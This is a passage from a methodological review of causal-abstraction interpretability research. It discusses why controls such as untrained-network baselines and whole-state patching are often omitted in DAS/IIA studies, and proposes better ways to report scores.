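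The amount of computation required is part of the reason. Doan and colleagues trained subspaces for four variables at two token positions in every second layer, with three seeds each. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers and Phi-4 Mini has 32, which makes roughly 800 searches, not counting the rank sweep. Repeating them on one untrained copy of each model would double the number. A third model, Gemma 3 12B, also passed the behavioural tests, but the researchers did not have enough computing resources to analyse it fully. Mueller and colleagues similarly did not search exhaustively for the best settings of the baseline methods in their benchmark.

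A smaller version of the untrained-network control would repeat only the searches behind the main results. Doan and colleagues' main table has 16 combinations of model, variable and position, which would take 48 searches with three seeds each. The comparison would slightly favour the trained network, because the researchers chose the layers where it did best. Searching a few more layers of the untrained network would reduce that advantage.

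Whole-state patching needs no training, so compute requirements cannot explain its absence. However, most of the papers in the sample appeared before Tanyel and Ayvaz proposed it as a general reference.

Researchers also rely on earlier work for their methods and their confidence in them. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* justifies choosing DAS by its top performance on CausalGym and by Wu and colleagues' finding that its alignments were robust and generalised well. Neither result replaces controls on the new experiment. DAS's lead on CausalGym comes largely from its training objective, and robustness on Alpaca's price task is weak evidence about how another model handles grammar. The two later grammar papers use the same one-dimensional design.

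Benchmarks influence which controls become routine. RAVEL scores whether a swap leaves other attributes unchanged, and the RAVEL experiment in *Bucketing the Good Apples* includes this requirement in both training and evaluation. No comparable benchmark score depends on how well the method does on an untrained network. CausalGym includes a control task with arbitrary words, but the control is not part of its main measure, the log odds ratio, which the 2025 filler-gap paper adopted.

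Software could make the omitted controls easier to run. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* and *Bucketing the Good Apples* both train DAS with pyvene, a library for interventions on neural networks. If such a library automatically reported scores for whole-state patching and for no swap, researchers would get two useful baselines with little extra work. Testing an untrained network by default would take more computation but hardly any more code.

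Lack of awareness is a less convincing explanation. Doan and colleagues cite the dispute about dormant pathways and the work on unnatural states, and designed their identity controls partly in response to such concerns. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* discusses the proof that unrestricted alignment maps can fit any algorithm. In response, it uses a linear map, compares it with a random subspace and tests predictions that an overfitted subspace would probably fail.

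Another obstacle is the lack of an agreed passing score. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* asks whether an IIA of 70% means that an analysis is mostly successful or that the algorithm is completely misleading. *Bucketing the Good Apples* treats scores near 100% as possibly adequate, scores near chance as uninformative and scores in between as a reason to investigate. Doan and colleagues mark some raw-polarity results as too weak to identify the variable, including a score of 41.7% but not one of 52.4%, and they give no cutoff.

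A universal cutoff would not help much, because the floors differ widely between tasks. Thresholds would have to be based on the distance from the task's floor and on the results of particular controls.

### Proposals for reporting

Some recent papers build a control into the reported number. Doan and colleagues use the lowest score over several controls, so a failure on a few difficult pairs is visible even when most pairs are easy. This minimum also falls when a researcher adds a harder control, so two minimum scores are comparable only if the experiments used the same set of controls. Publishing the separate scores as well would solve this problem.

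*One mechanism for many mental spaces* reports only the margin by which a learned subspace exceeds two baselines. One is a random subspace, and the other measures what a swap can achieve without using the proposed mechanism. Readers who see only the margin are less likely to credit the mechanism with the whole effect, but the margin depends on how strong the baseline is, and a random subspace is a weak one.

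Juan and colleagues put their scores on a scale between two reference points. They train a 22-dimensional subspace in one condition, such as addition from text, and apply it in another, such as addition from images:

recovery = (reused − random) / (trained there − random)

The terms are the IIAs, in the new condition, of the reused subspace, a random subspace and a subspace trained in that condition. Reusing a subspace between text and images for the same operation recovered 53.2%. Adding a fitted rotation and a single rescaling raised recovery to 91.4%. Rescaling alone recovered only 0.6%, and a random rotation failed, so the improvement depended on the fitted rotation. This measure is suitable for comparing conditions, but a recovery of 100% only means that the reused subspace does as well as the trained one. It can't be used to detect whether the search inflated the trained subspace's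 effect.

Another proposal is to report the share of the input space that an algorithm explains at a given IIA, which *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* calls the strength of a hypothesis. An algorithm that works perfectly on half of the inputs and one that works moderately well on all of them could have the same average IIA but different strengths at an IIA threshold of 1. Each group of inputs also needs a score measured without a swap, as the example of the English-speaking cities shows.

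According to *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), IIA leaves out the high-level causal model's variables, mechanisms and causal graph. Better ways of summarising IIA cannot fix this.

These conventions and Tanyel and Ayvaz's three-step check come from separate papers. A single paper could combine them by reporting the lowest score over its controls, the score without a swap and the effect of whole-state patching for the same subspace.
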